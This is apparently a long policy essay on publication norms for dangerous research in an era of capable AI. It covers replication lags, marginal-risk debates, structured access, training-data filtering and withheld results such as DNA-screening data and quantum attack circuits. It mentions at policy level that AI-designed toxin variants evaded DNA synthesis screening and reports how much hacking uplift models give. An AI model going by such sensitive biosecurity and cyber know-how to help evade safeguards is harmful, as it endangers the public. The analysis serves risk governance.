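A publication most helps attackers who can use it but would not have worked it out themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, the zone includes nearly everyone able to apply it. If the publication is a ready-made exploit, the zone extends down to people with very little skill. Within one project, the central idea therefore matters most to strong groups that were close to finding it themselves, the code to weaker groups, and the weights to anyone who cannot afford the training run.

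People who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources to do it, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), though wide access to AI could narrow the gap between intent and ability. AI also changes which people a paper would help, adding those who could not previously have applied the result and removing those who can now discover it without the paper.

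An invented example shows how these two movements combine. Suppose that N = 1,000 people would misuse a certain result if they could. The number whom publication newly enables is

N × P(can apply) × (1 − P(would have it anyway))

| AI capability (illustrative) | P(can apply) | P(would have it anyway) | Able to attack if unpublished | Able to attack if published | Newly enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
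| Low | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.6 | 180 | 300 | 120 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.98 | 882 | 900 | 18 |

As capabilities grow, the effect of publishing rises and then falls, while the number of capable attackers keeps rising. At the low level, withholding the result stops nine of ten potential attacks. At the high level, it stops 18 of 900, or 2 per cent, even though the overall danger is far greater.

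This shape depends on AI helping people apply results before it helps them make discoveries. Between the low and middle levels, the share of people who can apply the result grows thirtyfold, while the share who would lack it without publication falls only from 0.9 to 0.4. Above the middle level, the share who can apply it can at most roughly triple, because it cannot exceed one, while the share who would lack it falls to a twentieth of its middle-level value. In general, publishing matters increasingly as long as the first share grows by a larger factor than the second shrinks.

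The pattern depends on the assumptions. If the result rests on an insight that AI cannot easily rediscover, the chance of having it anyway might stay at 0.6, and publication at the high capability level would enable 360 people. If the main obstacle is laboratory skill, AI might make the result easy to rediscover before people have the skill to use it. With a 0.05 chance of being able to use the result and a 0.9 chance of having it anyway, publication would enable five people.

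The formula also has weaknesses. It treats every attacker as equally dangerous and assumes their number is fixed. A reviewer has to estimate the chance of having the knowledge anyway only among people who can apply it. These people are more likely to find it themselves, so using the average for all 1,000 would overstate the effect of publishing. The chance of having the knowledge anyway also depends on the date chosen, so the reviewer has to estimate how long others would take to reproduce the work. Finally, the formula leaves out defenders.

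### How the balance changes with scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled an attacker and a defender who search the same software for flaws. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it as well. Let V be the number of flaws, and A and D the attacker's and defender's efforts, in units that each find one flaw on average. The expected number of usable flaws is

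E = min(V, A) × (V − min(V, D)) / V

If an attacker and a defender search for the same ten flaws with equal effort and each finds two, the attacker expects 2 × 8/10 = 1.6 usable flaws, meaning ones the defender hasn't found. The expected number rises to 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. More searching helps the attacker at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

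Publishing a flaw-finding tool increases both sides' effort, and whether that helps the attacker or the defender depends on where they start on this curve. An increase from two units each to five helps the attacker, while an increase from five to eight helps the defender. If only the defender gets the tool and goes from two units to eight while the attacker stays at two, the expected number of usable flaws falls to 0.4, which is a good argument for giving such tools to defenders first.

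The model assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the model predicts. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that automated tools might have this effect, and the kernel's duplicate reports are some evidence that they do. Other assumptions make the model too favourable to the defender. It assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, that finding a flaw fixes it, and that the defender keeps pace with the attacker. In practice, many users stay exposed for some time after a flaw is found, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* doubts that the organisations it describes keep pace with attackers.

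The pattern may not hold outside software. Garfinkel and Dafoe give sufficient conditions for it, and the one most often in doubt is that a defender who spends enough can cover every point of attack. They think missile defence probably fails this condition, because interceptors fired densely enough to form a wall would interfere with one another. If so, more missiles on both sides would mean more hits. They left pathogens for later work, but the condition looks doubtful there too, because a defender would need a treatment ready for every pathogen someone might make.

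*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side has the advantage is probably not very useful, because the aim is to push the balance towards defence either way. That is reasonable advice for a government, but a team with a finished tool still has to guess whether releasing it would help attackers or defenders more.

### "Someone else will publish it"

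Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They would exclude from the decision to publish two common arguments that a publication does no harm, namely that another group will soon publish the same thing and that the literature already contains most of it.

A publication norm cannot get laboratories to withhold a result together if each may cite the others as an excuse to publish. Suppose five laboratories have the same result and, without a norm, each independently has a 50 per cent chance of publishing it. If one withholds, there is still a 94 per cent chance that another will publish, so its restraint seems almost pointless, and all five can reason this way. But if all five follow a common rule and withhold, the chance of publication falls from 97 per cent to zero.

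The argument works only if everyone who could publish accepts the norm. If ten more groups do not accept it, and each has the same even chance of publishing, somebody will almost certainly publish whatever the five do. More capable AI increases the number of such groups, so the excuse that someone else would publish anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe rejected in 2020, becomes true more often. The excuse still should not count when the other potential publisher is a colleague who could be asked to wait. A norm can require anyone who uses it to name the other group and say whether they have contacted it.

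The kernel's maintainers have in effect accepted the excuse for bugs found with AI, since nobody can coordinate all the people who might find one. But they still ask finders to mention that a reproducer, a program that triggers the bug, is available without posting it. Even when many people are likely to know about a flaw, fewer may have a working way to exploit it.

### Measuring risk against what is already available

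Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, disagree with Shevlane and Dafoe about existing knowledge. They think it should be central to the assessment. Their subject is models with open weights, and they ask about marginal risk, meaning the risk that such a model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. The analysis has six steps:

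1. Name the threat and the people behind it.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models as well. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made it easy for non-experts to target a particular person, some of the models ran on a phone, and nobody could recall the copies already in circulation. When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework, they found the risk analysis incomplete in six. The *Frontier Open-Weight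 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such baselines.

The sixth step proved useful. Kapoor and colleagues stated that their verdict on software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Readers can therefore see which assumptions to recheck after the surge in bug reports in 2026.

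The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that the baseline rises over time. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5 per cent to the existing risk. Fifteen releases in a row could each pass and together double the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose own members use the method, calls this "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* adds that a developer can pass any such test by taking smaller steps, and that if ten companies each add 1 per cent in a month, the total rises by 10 per cent. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting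 comparable evaluations. Anyone making the same comparison afterwards could include those models in the baseline.

Judging a model's risk by comparison with a competitor's model is particularly doubtful. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies referred to such comparisons in their safety frameworks. A company could use one to justify lowering its safeguards when a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones. The total risk of misuse would stay the same only if criminals knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues considered the last condition unlikely and the other two questionable. They compared the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease.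 Each mine's operator can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

Defenders of the method can reply that a fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a standard fixed in, say, 2023 could handicap careful developers while others go ahead, and would ignore changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. OpenAI's framework sets conditions meant to limit the creep. The company must confirm what the rival has done, announce that it is lowering its safeguards, and keep them stronger than the rival's.

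A commenter on the blog post gave a different reply, which assumed that each developer was 80 per cent likely to build a system that could kill everyone and only 10 per cent likely to have made it safe by then. Under those assumptions, going from two developers to three adds only 2.88 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The author conceded that the post's calculation had been too naive. But the commenter's figures also imply a total chance of disaster of about 89 per cent with three developers, so the added risk can be small even when the total risk is very high.

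In the high-capability row of the worked example, the marginal figure is 18 and the total is 900. The 18 is the right number for deciding whether to withhold one paper, because withholding it could prevent no more than that. A funder or government can use the 900 to decide how much to spend on defence, and whether the field needs a common restriction that no laboratory would adopt alone. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) asks developers to state whether their baseline includes the AI models already available. A publication norm could go a little further and require both figures on the review form, with the marginal figure measured against the present and the total against a fixed year.

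## Estimating how long withholding will work

An estimate of how much withholding a result would prevent holds only for a particular date. A laboratory may be the only one with the result in January, but several others may have it by June, and withholding it then prevents very little. Withholding usually achieves a delay, so somebody has to estimate how long the delay will last and what people could do during it.

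In March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner at which guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish inventions such as a video generator or a tool for finding software flaws. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley concluded from the exercise, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, that a refusal to publish might hold back similar research for only a few months or years. They thought review panels would do better to plan for delaying publication than for preventing it. A panel would then ask how much lead time a defence needs, and whether a few central organisations could put it in place if warned.

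### Replication lag and defence time

The comparison is between replication lag, the time from withholding a result until someone else reproduces it, and defence time, the time defenders need to prepare a protection and get it adopted. If the lag is four months and the defence takes nine, someone else will reproduce the result before the protection is in place.

| What the laboratory does | Attackers have the result | The defence is ready | Months of exposure |
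|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once | Month 0 | Month 9 | 9 |
| Withholds and tells nobody | Month 4 | Month 13 | 9 |
| Withholds and briefs defenders on the first day | Month 4 | Month 9 | 5 |

The silent delay postpones the nine months of exposure without shortening them. The table may also understate the exposure, because it assumes that defenders hear about the second discovery immediately, and they would start later if the second group kept quiet. Postponement can still help, since a defence may be developed for unrelated reasons in the meantime, but a laboratory can hardly plan on that. If the laboratory briefs defenders, the exposure is the defence time minus the replication lag, or zero if the lag is longer.

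The defence time depends largely on slow adopters. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change tactics in a week.

### How falling costs spread a capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown explained in 2023 why replication lags end even when nobody leaks anything, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which builds on earlier work by Tucker and colleagues about data. A given sum spent on computing buys more performance as chips get cheaper and better algorithms need fewer operations. This has an access effect, in which more people can afford a fixed level of performance over time, and a performance effect, in which the biggest spenders use the same improvements to reach levels nobody had reached before.

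The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and by the time others reach it, they usually have something better, which they may be able to use for defence. Their lead shrinks when performance at a task nears its ceiling, as with recognising handwritten digits, which programs have done with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s.

The formula for GPT-2's falling cost can put dates on the access effect for any result. If reproducing the result costs C today and the cost falls by a factor g each year, someone with a budget of B can afford it after t years, where

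t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

A group with $100,000 would have to wait 4.2 years to reproduce a result that now costs $10 million if g = 3, and two years if g = 10.

The lower rate is close to past declines in training costs. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price, a factor of about 3.2 a year. Karpathy estimated a factor of 2.5 a year for GPT-2. The rate of ten is a guess at what might happen if AI speeds up the research that makes training cheaper.

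Most of the decline comes from algorithms. The price of a given amount of computing on AI chips halved about every two years, and on that trend alone the hundredfold fall in the example would take 13 years. Publication norms can therefore affect g. Keeping general efficiency methods private would lengthen every lag that depends on cost, but it would also make legitimate research more expensive. Commercial secrecy already has some of this effect. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown thought that algorithmic advances had begun to spread mainly when employees changed companies.

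The model has some gaps. It sets the wait at zero for any company that already has the money, even though the company may lack the idea. C should be the cost of repeating the work, which is usually well below the original cost because whoever repeats it can skip many of the failed attempts. A single published trick can also cut the cost far more in a week than the formula allows in a year.

### When several teams are looking for the same thing

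When rivals can already afford the research, how long withholding works depends more on chance than on cost. If n teams work on a problem independently, each with the same constant rate r of solving it per year, the probability that none has succeeded after t years is e^(−nrt), and the expected wait for the first solution is 1/(nr) years. Five teams with a yearly rate of 0.2 each should take a year on average to produce the first solution. If better AI raises each team's rate tenfold, the average wait falls to about five weeks.

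The average is a bad basis for a deadline, because the first success often comes much sooner.

| | Rate of 0.2 a year | Rate of 2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wait for the first success | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| Chance that nobody succeeds within three months | 78% | 8% |
| Longest delay with a 90% chance of holding | 38 days | 4 days |

Real teams are less independent than this. They read the same papers and increasingly use the same AI models, so they may all fail for a long time and then all succeed in the same week after a new model comes out. Linux kernel bug reporters now find the same flaws on the same day in much the same way. The rate also isn't constant, since a team that has worked for a year is normally closer than one that started yesterday. Nor will AI speed up all work equally, and a tenfold rise is easier to imagine for a proof or a program than for a result that depends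 on months of laboratory work.

The hardest input to estimate is n. A laboratory knows its public competitors, but it may not know about a government agency or a criminal group. The model also counts only discoveries, but the first team to succeed may keep the result private or give it directly to defenders.

### Measured lags

The best data on lags concern models with open weights, which anyone can download. Analysts measure the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. Edwards and Emberson (2026) did this for the research group Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects this and other measurements, including Barry's measurement of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security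 Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Raschka (2026) counted the days for individual releases in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, fitted curves to METR's time horizons.

| What the test measured | Models or period | Lag | Source |
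|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | To October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| Time horizon | To September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days | Raschka |
| Hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
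| Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

These figures show no steady trend. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The gap may now be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a November 2026 article in Tom's Hardware, projected that it could reach nine months because Chinese developers were losing access to advanced chips and American companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models' output.

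The difference in ability between open-weight and closed models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a four-month lag meant that closed models could handle tasks about one and a half times as long. With a doubling every four months, the same lag means tasks twice as long. A sudden jump in ability makes the lag figure even less useful. AISI warned that its result did not predict when open-weight models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability it had seen. The US government's evaluators at CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

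The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure is probably a better guide to what an attacker could do. For a norm about a specific misuse, a private test of that misuse would be the best measure.

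Applying these lags to a secret takes more care. Competitors could use the closed models in these comparisons and learn from their answers from the day of release, which they can't do with an unreleased model. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the lag from discovery longer than the lag from release. But a rival with its own closed models may catch up long before anyone publishes weights.

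Someone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. One version of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 specialised chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. An attacker without expensive hardware might therefore have to wait longer than four months, unless a hosting company rents out the larger model.

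The price of using a given level of AI capability has fallen about as quickly as the cost of training a model to reach it. According to Mozilla figures in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) in three years, or by a factor of about 3.7 a year. AISI compared the costs of two models on hacking tasks that both always solved. At the developers' advertised prices, a task cost $12.50 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later.

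Evidence about unpublished methods is much thinner. OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing the training method. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months later, with open weights, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Outsiders took about six months to reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result. But such cases are known only because somebody succeeded and said so. The record omits methods that have stayed secret for years, as well as those that competitors worked out within weeks but never announced.

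### The adaptation buffer

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between the first dangerous models and their spread an adaptation buffer, and argues that people should use it to build defences. The essay responds to a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to keep such models away from malicious actors by tracking chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards. Toner thinks these measures could suit a policy aimed at the most advanced systems of the day, which need huge computing clusters, but would work poorly for one aimed at a fixed capability. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid, for example, stays just as dangerous as it gets cheaper to build, so the authorities would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the authorities had to scrutinise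 anyone with a large enough plot of land.

The buffer can be longer than the replication lag because it starts when people can clearly see a capability coming. If a defence takes nine months to build and the lag is four months, defenders need five months' warning. Toner therefore recommends better forecasting as well as modest delays in release, and praises companies for testing how much their models help people make biological weapons. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that danger had already begun.

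Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no lag. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so it urges governments and others to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

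### How a rumour can shorten the lag

In both models, everyone works at a pace unaffected by the withheld result. In practice, news that a result exists can make other teams work faster. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had tried it after rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem. *A Modest Proposal* (2026), a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, quotes this explanation and an account in which OpenAI says it heard the rumour on 1 September and started that day, so it needed a week.

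The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had been working on the problem for a year with Tristan Buckmaster and some help from AI agents. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI received more than a rumour. The blog's author had heard that Alpöge told colleagues the pair were close to a solution, and that the news reached OpenAI, possibly with some information about their methods. Altman spoke of rumours on the internet, but the earliest one the author could find there was from 4 September, three days after OpenAI says it began work. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026), and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

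If only a rumour passed, knowing that a problem could be solved was enough for a strong rival to solve it within a week. If methods passed too, the case is mainly evidence about leaks. Either way, a four-month lag, taken from the open-weight data, would not have been a safe assumption. The rumour may also have mattered less than the dates suggest, because AI companies had probably been trying their new models on such problems anyway. OpenAI says it committed so much computing, worth more than $10 million by one estimate, because it had got good results on an easier problem. Few groups could have responded to the rumour on that scale.

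In the second model, a rumour raises every team's rate at once. A laboratory can avoid this by keeping a result's existence secret, but it then gives up public credit and has to warn defenders privately, and each person it tells might talk. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted some risk of speeding up other teams in December 2026, when they announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography without naming the algorithms. Guests at the 2019 dinner worried that leaks sometimes force an organisation to decide about publication before it is ready. A plan to withhold a result should therefore include what to publish if news of it leaks early.

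### The case against withholding

Withholding can create false confidence. With five teams at the original rate of 0.2, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody else has the result after a year, and a 14 per cent chance after two. When a rival does succeed, anyone relying on the laboratory's restriction, such as a regulator who put off paying for a defence, may have no sign that anything has changed.

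Restricting access to a model may also achieve less than its developer hopes. Vals, an evaluation company, tested models on breaking into two simulated company networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved users met about 81 per cent of the goals, and a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73 per cent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026). An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. OpenAI's model had a clearer lead in the harder network, where the model had to get from one company into another. It met 27 of the 31 goals there, and DeepSeek's met 21.

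Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the work, including the claim that it is dangerous. If a laboratory overestimates the danger of its own method, it will withhold the method for no benefit, and no outsider can correct the mistake. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, *A Modest Proposal* asked OpenAI to document which agents, prompts and training data it had used and when, partly to help settle who deserved priority.

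Withholding can also leave out defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, The Next Web reports. A defender in that position benefits from what is publicly available and may not be on anyone's early-access list.

### Short delays with a task attached

The case for a delay is strongest when specific people will use it for a specific task. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large companies early access to Mythos Preview, which finds software flaws and writes working exploits. A post quoted by Mediafax describes a study of 13 of these companies. They disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than expected, based on a comparison group of Chinese technology firms, and their own security teams went from finding about four flaws a month to 32. The gain was only about 40 per cent when compared with large firms outside China. Anthropic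 also chose the companies, and some users may not have repaired the disclosed flaws. Still, even the smaller gain suggests that defenders used the time.

A norm can require laboratories to state what each delay should give people time to do. For example, a laboratory with a new voice-cloning method might worry about banks that identify customers by voice. Delaying publication cannot protect everyone who trusts a familiar voice on the telephone, but it can give the banks time to change that procedure. The laboratory might withhold the code until the banks it has briefed use another check, but for no more than 60 days, and reconsider at once if someone else publishes an equivalent.

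With five rival teams at the original rate, there is a 15 per cent chance that one of them will have the method before the 60 days are up. At ten times the rate, the chance is 81 per cent. Even then, the delay is worth having if the banks start immediately, because each day before a rival succeeds shortens their exposure by a day. But the banks should be told to expect less than 60 days and to start with what they can do in the first week, such as refusing large transfers to new accounts when a voice is the only proof of identity.

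## Choosing what to release, to whom and in what order

The banks in the voice-cloning example need to know that the method exists, how convincing it is and when criminals might have it. They don't need the code. A laboratory that holds something back therefore still has to decide what to release instead. For models, Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* sets out six levels, from least to most open: no access outside the developer, staged release, use on the developer's website, use through a programming interface, downloadable weights, and a model published with its code and data. Researchers have a similar range of options for their results. They can publish everything, leave out details, share with a few vetted people, prove a claim without revealing its basis, announce only that a result exists, or keep quiet.

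Apart from full publication, each option protects a result only from people who cannot get round it, and that group shrinks as capabilities grow.

### AI systems as readers

Science loses nothing from full publication, which is the best choice when attackers gain little from it or defenders can respond quickly. Authors could once assume that their readers were a few thousand specialists. Developers now train language models on public text, so people who have never heard of a paper can learn its contents from a model. Retracting the paper does not remove it from models already trained on it.

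AI agents can also search old papers for a piece that is missing from a new one. This weakens the mildest restriction, publishing a paper without some of its details. Leaving out settings, code or failed attempts makes the result harder for other scientists to check, and stops only readers who cannot work out the missing details. Authors who omit a key step should check whether one of their earlier papers contains it. A team at Google was aware of this problem in the case described below.

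For science, the only drawback of staged release is delay, but the approach works only if outsiders cannot make the next version themselves. GPT-2's four stages took nine months. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about four months in general ability, so on the same schedule the last stages would probably come after someone else had released an equivalent model.

### Vetted access to biological data

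Sharing with vetted people works best when those who need the material are few and easy to identify, as with companies that make DNA to order. These companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, with the biochemist David Baker, tested whether AI could get past the screening. They used AI to write alternative genetic codes for ricin, a poison, and sent them to four of the companies. Nearly all of the potentially harmful sequences passed, according to The Tech (2025). At a workshop in October 2023, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the team against distributing its paper.

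As the project grew, the researchers generated DNA codes for more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, and worked with four DNA companies to test and patch the screening software. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the fix went to DNA companies around the world. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2025, two years after the workshop. Horvitz says in *The Paraphrase Project* that updated software can flag proteins of concern even after someone has altered their sequences with design tools.

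The paper is public, but the most sensitive data are not. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation whose technical lead co-wrote the paper, holds them in tiers according to how dangerous they are. Researchers apply to IBBIS for access, explaining who they are and why they want the data. IBBIS makes the decision, so Microsoft doesn't have to judge requests that might come from its critics or competitors. But anyone who wants to check the results has to wait for approval, and a good researcher without a well-known employer may find approval harder to get.

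The arrangement depends on outsiders being unable to produce similar data. A capable group could use design tools to make its own variants, although it would not know which ones get past the screening. That protection is weakening, since the AI agents that Liu and colleagues tested already beat the median expert at evading DNA screening. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues returned to the subject in July 2026 with *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. If DNA companies adopt a different kind of screening, IBBIS may be able to open some of the old data, because knowing how to beat the old method will be less useful.

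### Letting people use a model without handing it over

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed that developers let people use an AI system, usually over the internet, without letting them copy or alter it. The developer can then monitor use, refuse some requests and close accounts. It can also tighten the rules after release, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

Structured access limits scientific research. Scientists cannot examine the model's internal workings unless the developer allows it, and they may be unable to repeat an experiment if the developer changes or withdraws the model. Structured access also assumes that the developer can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. In computer security the two can look identical, because a company testing its own defences and an attacker may ask for the same exploit.

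In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a narrow form of structured access. It withheld the model from everyone else because of a leap in hacking ability. An outside review by Epoch AI, "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less clear evidence that it was much better at finding them in practice.

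That difference affects who should have access. Attackers need a working exploit, while defenders mainly need to find and repair flaws, although an exploit helps them decide which repairs are urgent. Epoch AI's finding is therefore stronger evidence for keeping the model from the public than for the claim that Glasswing's members gained a great deal. The larger number of flaws the members disclosed still suggests that they gained something.

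The restriction on this class of model was short. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model ("Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5", June 2026). This is gentler than refusing, since a legitimate user who sets off the filter by mistake still gets an answer. But the weaker model sets the limit on what a criminal can get from a redirected request, so each time Anthropic replaces it with a better one, somebody needs to check that the replacement is still weak enough.

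Structured access loses most of its value once people can download an equivalent model. In October 2026, downloadable models were six to seven months behind restricted ones at hacking, so a developer that restricts a model because of its hacking ability should already be planning for when the restriction stops mattering.

### Taking abilities out before releasing the weights

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights cannot rely on monitoring, but it can try to keep the model from learning dangerous capabilities. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* lists restricted training data, usage logs and access control among the possible safeguards for protein-design models. Of these three, only restricted training data still has an effect after someone downloads the weights.

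Evo 2, a DNA model with open weights, is the best-known example in biology of leaving hazardous data out of training. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Researchers can still study the model freely, but it is less useful for legitimate work on those viruses, such as vaccine design. This protection works only if users cannot restore the missing knowledge. Many of the excluded genomes are in public databases, so a group with enough skill and computing power could train the model further on them, and AI agents reduce the skill required.

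The Chinese company Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights on 4 November. According to The Next Web's "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

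Moonshot's filtering raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. This is probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Filtering may work better for viral genomes, because a model that has never seen them cannot easily reconstruct them from the DNA of bacteria.

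Moonshot and Anthropic accepted different risks. Anthropic kept control of a very capable model and could correct its filters after a mistake. Moonshot gave researchers and defenders a model they could inspect and run on their own machines, but it cannot recall the model if the filtering proves inadequate. Under a norm that allows filtered releases, developers should report the score after filtering as well as the reduction, because a cut of 9.5 points sounds substantial on its own but leaves a score of 81.

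### Google's withheld quantum circuits

In March 2026 researchers at Google Quantum AI and their collaborators tried something more unusual after finding a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer resources. This cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much web traffic, and no existing quantum computer can break it. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) estimated that an attack would need either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. (Logical qubits are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates are resource-intensive operations that largely determine the running time.) The paper estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough, nearly a twentyfold reduction from earlier estimates.

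The team published these figures but withheld the circuits, the step-by-step lists of operations that achieve them. It had published its earlier work on breaking RSA, another common form of cryptography, in full. This time it argued that a detailed blueprint could help attackers, and that computer security practice already allows long embargoes for problems that are hard to fix. The figures had to be public because people who overestimate the cost of an attack may put off replacing their cryptography. They also had to be believable, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, and an alarming estimate without evidence could do damage even if it were wrong.

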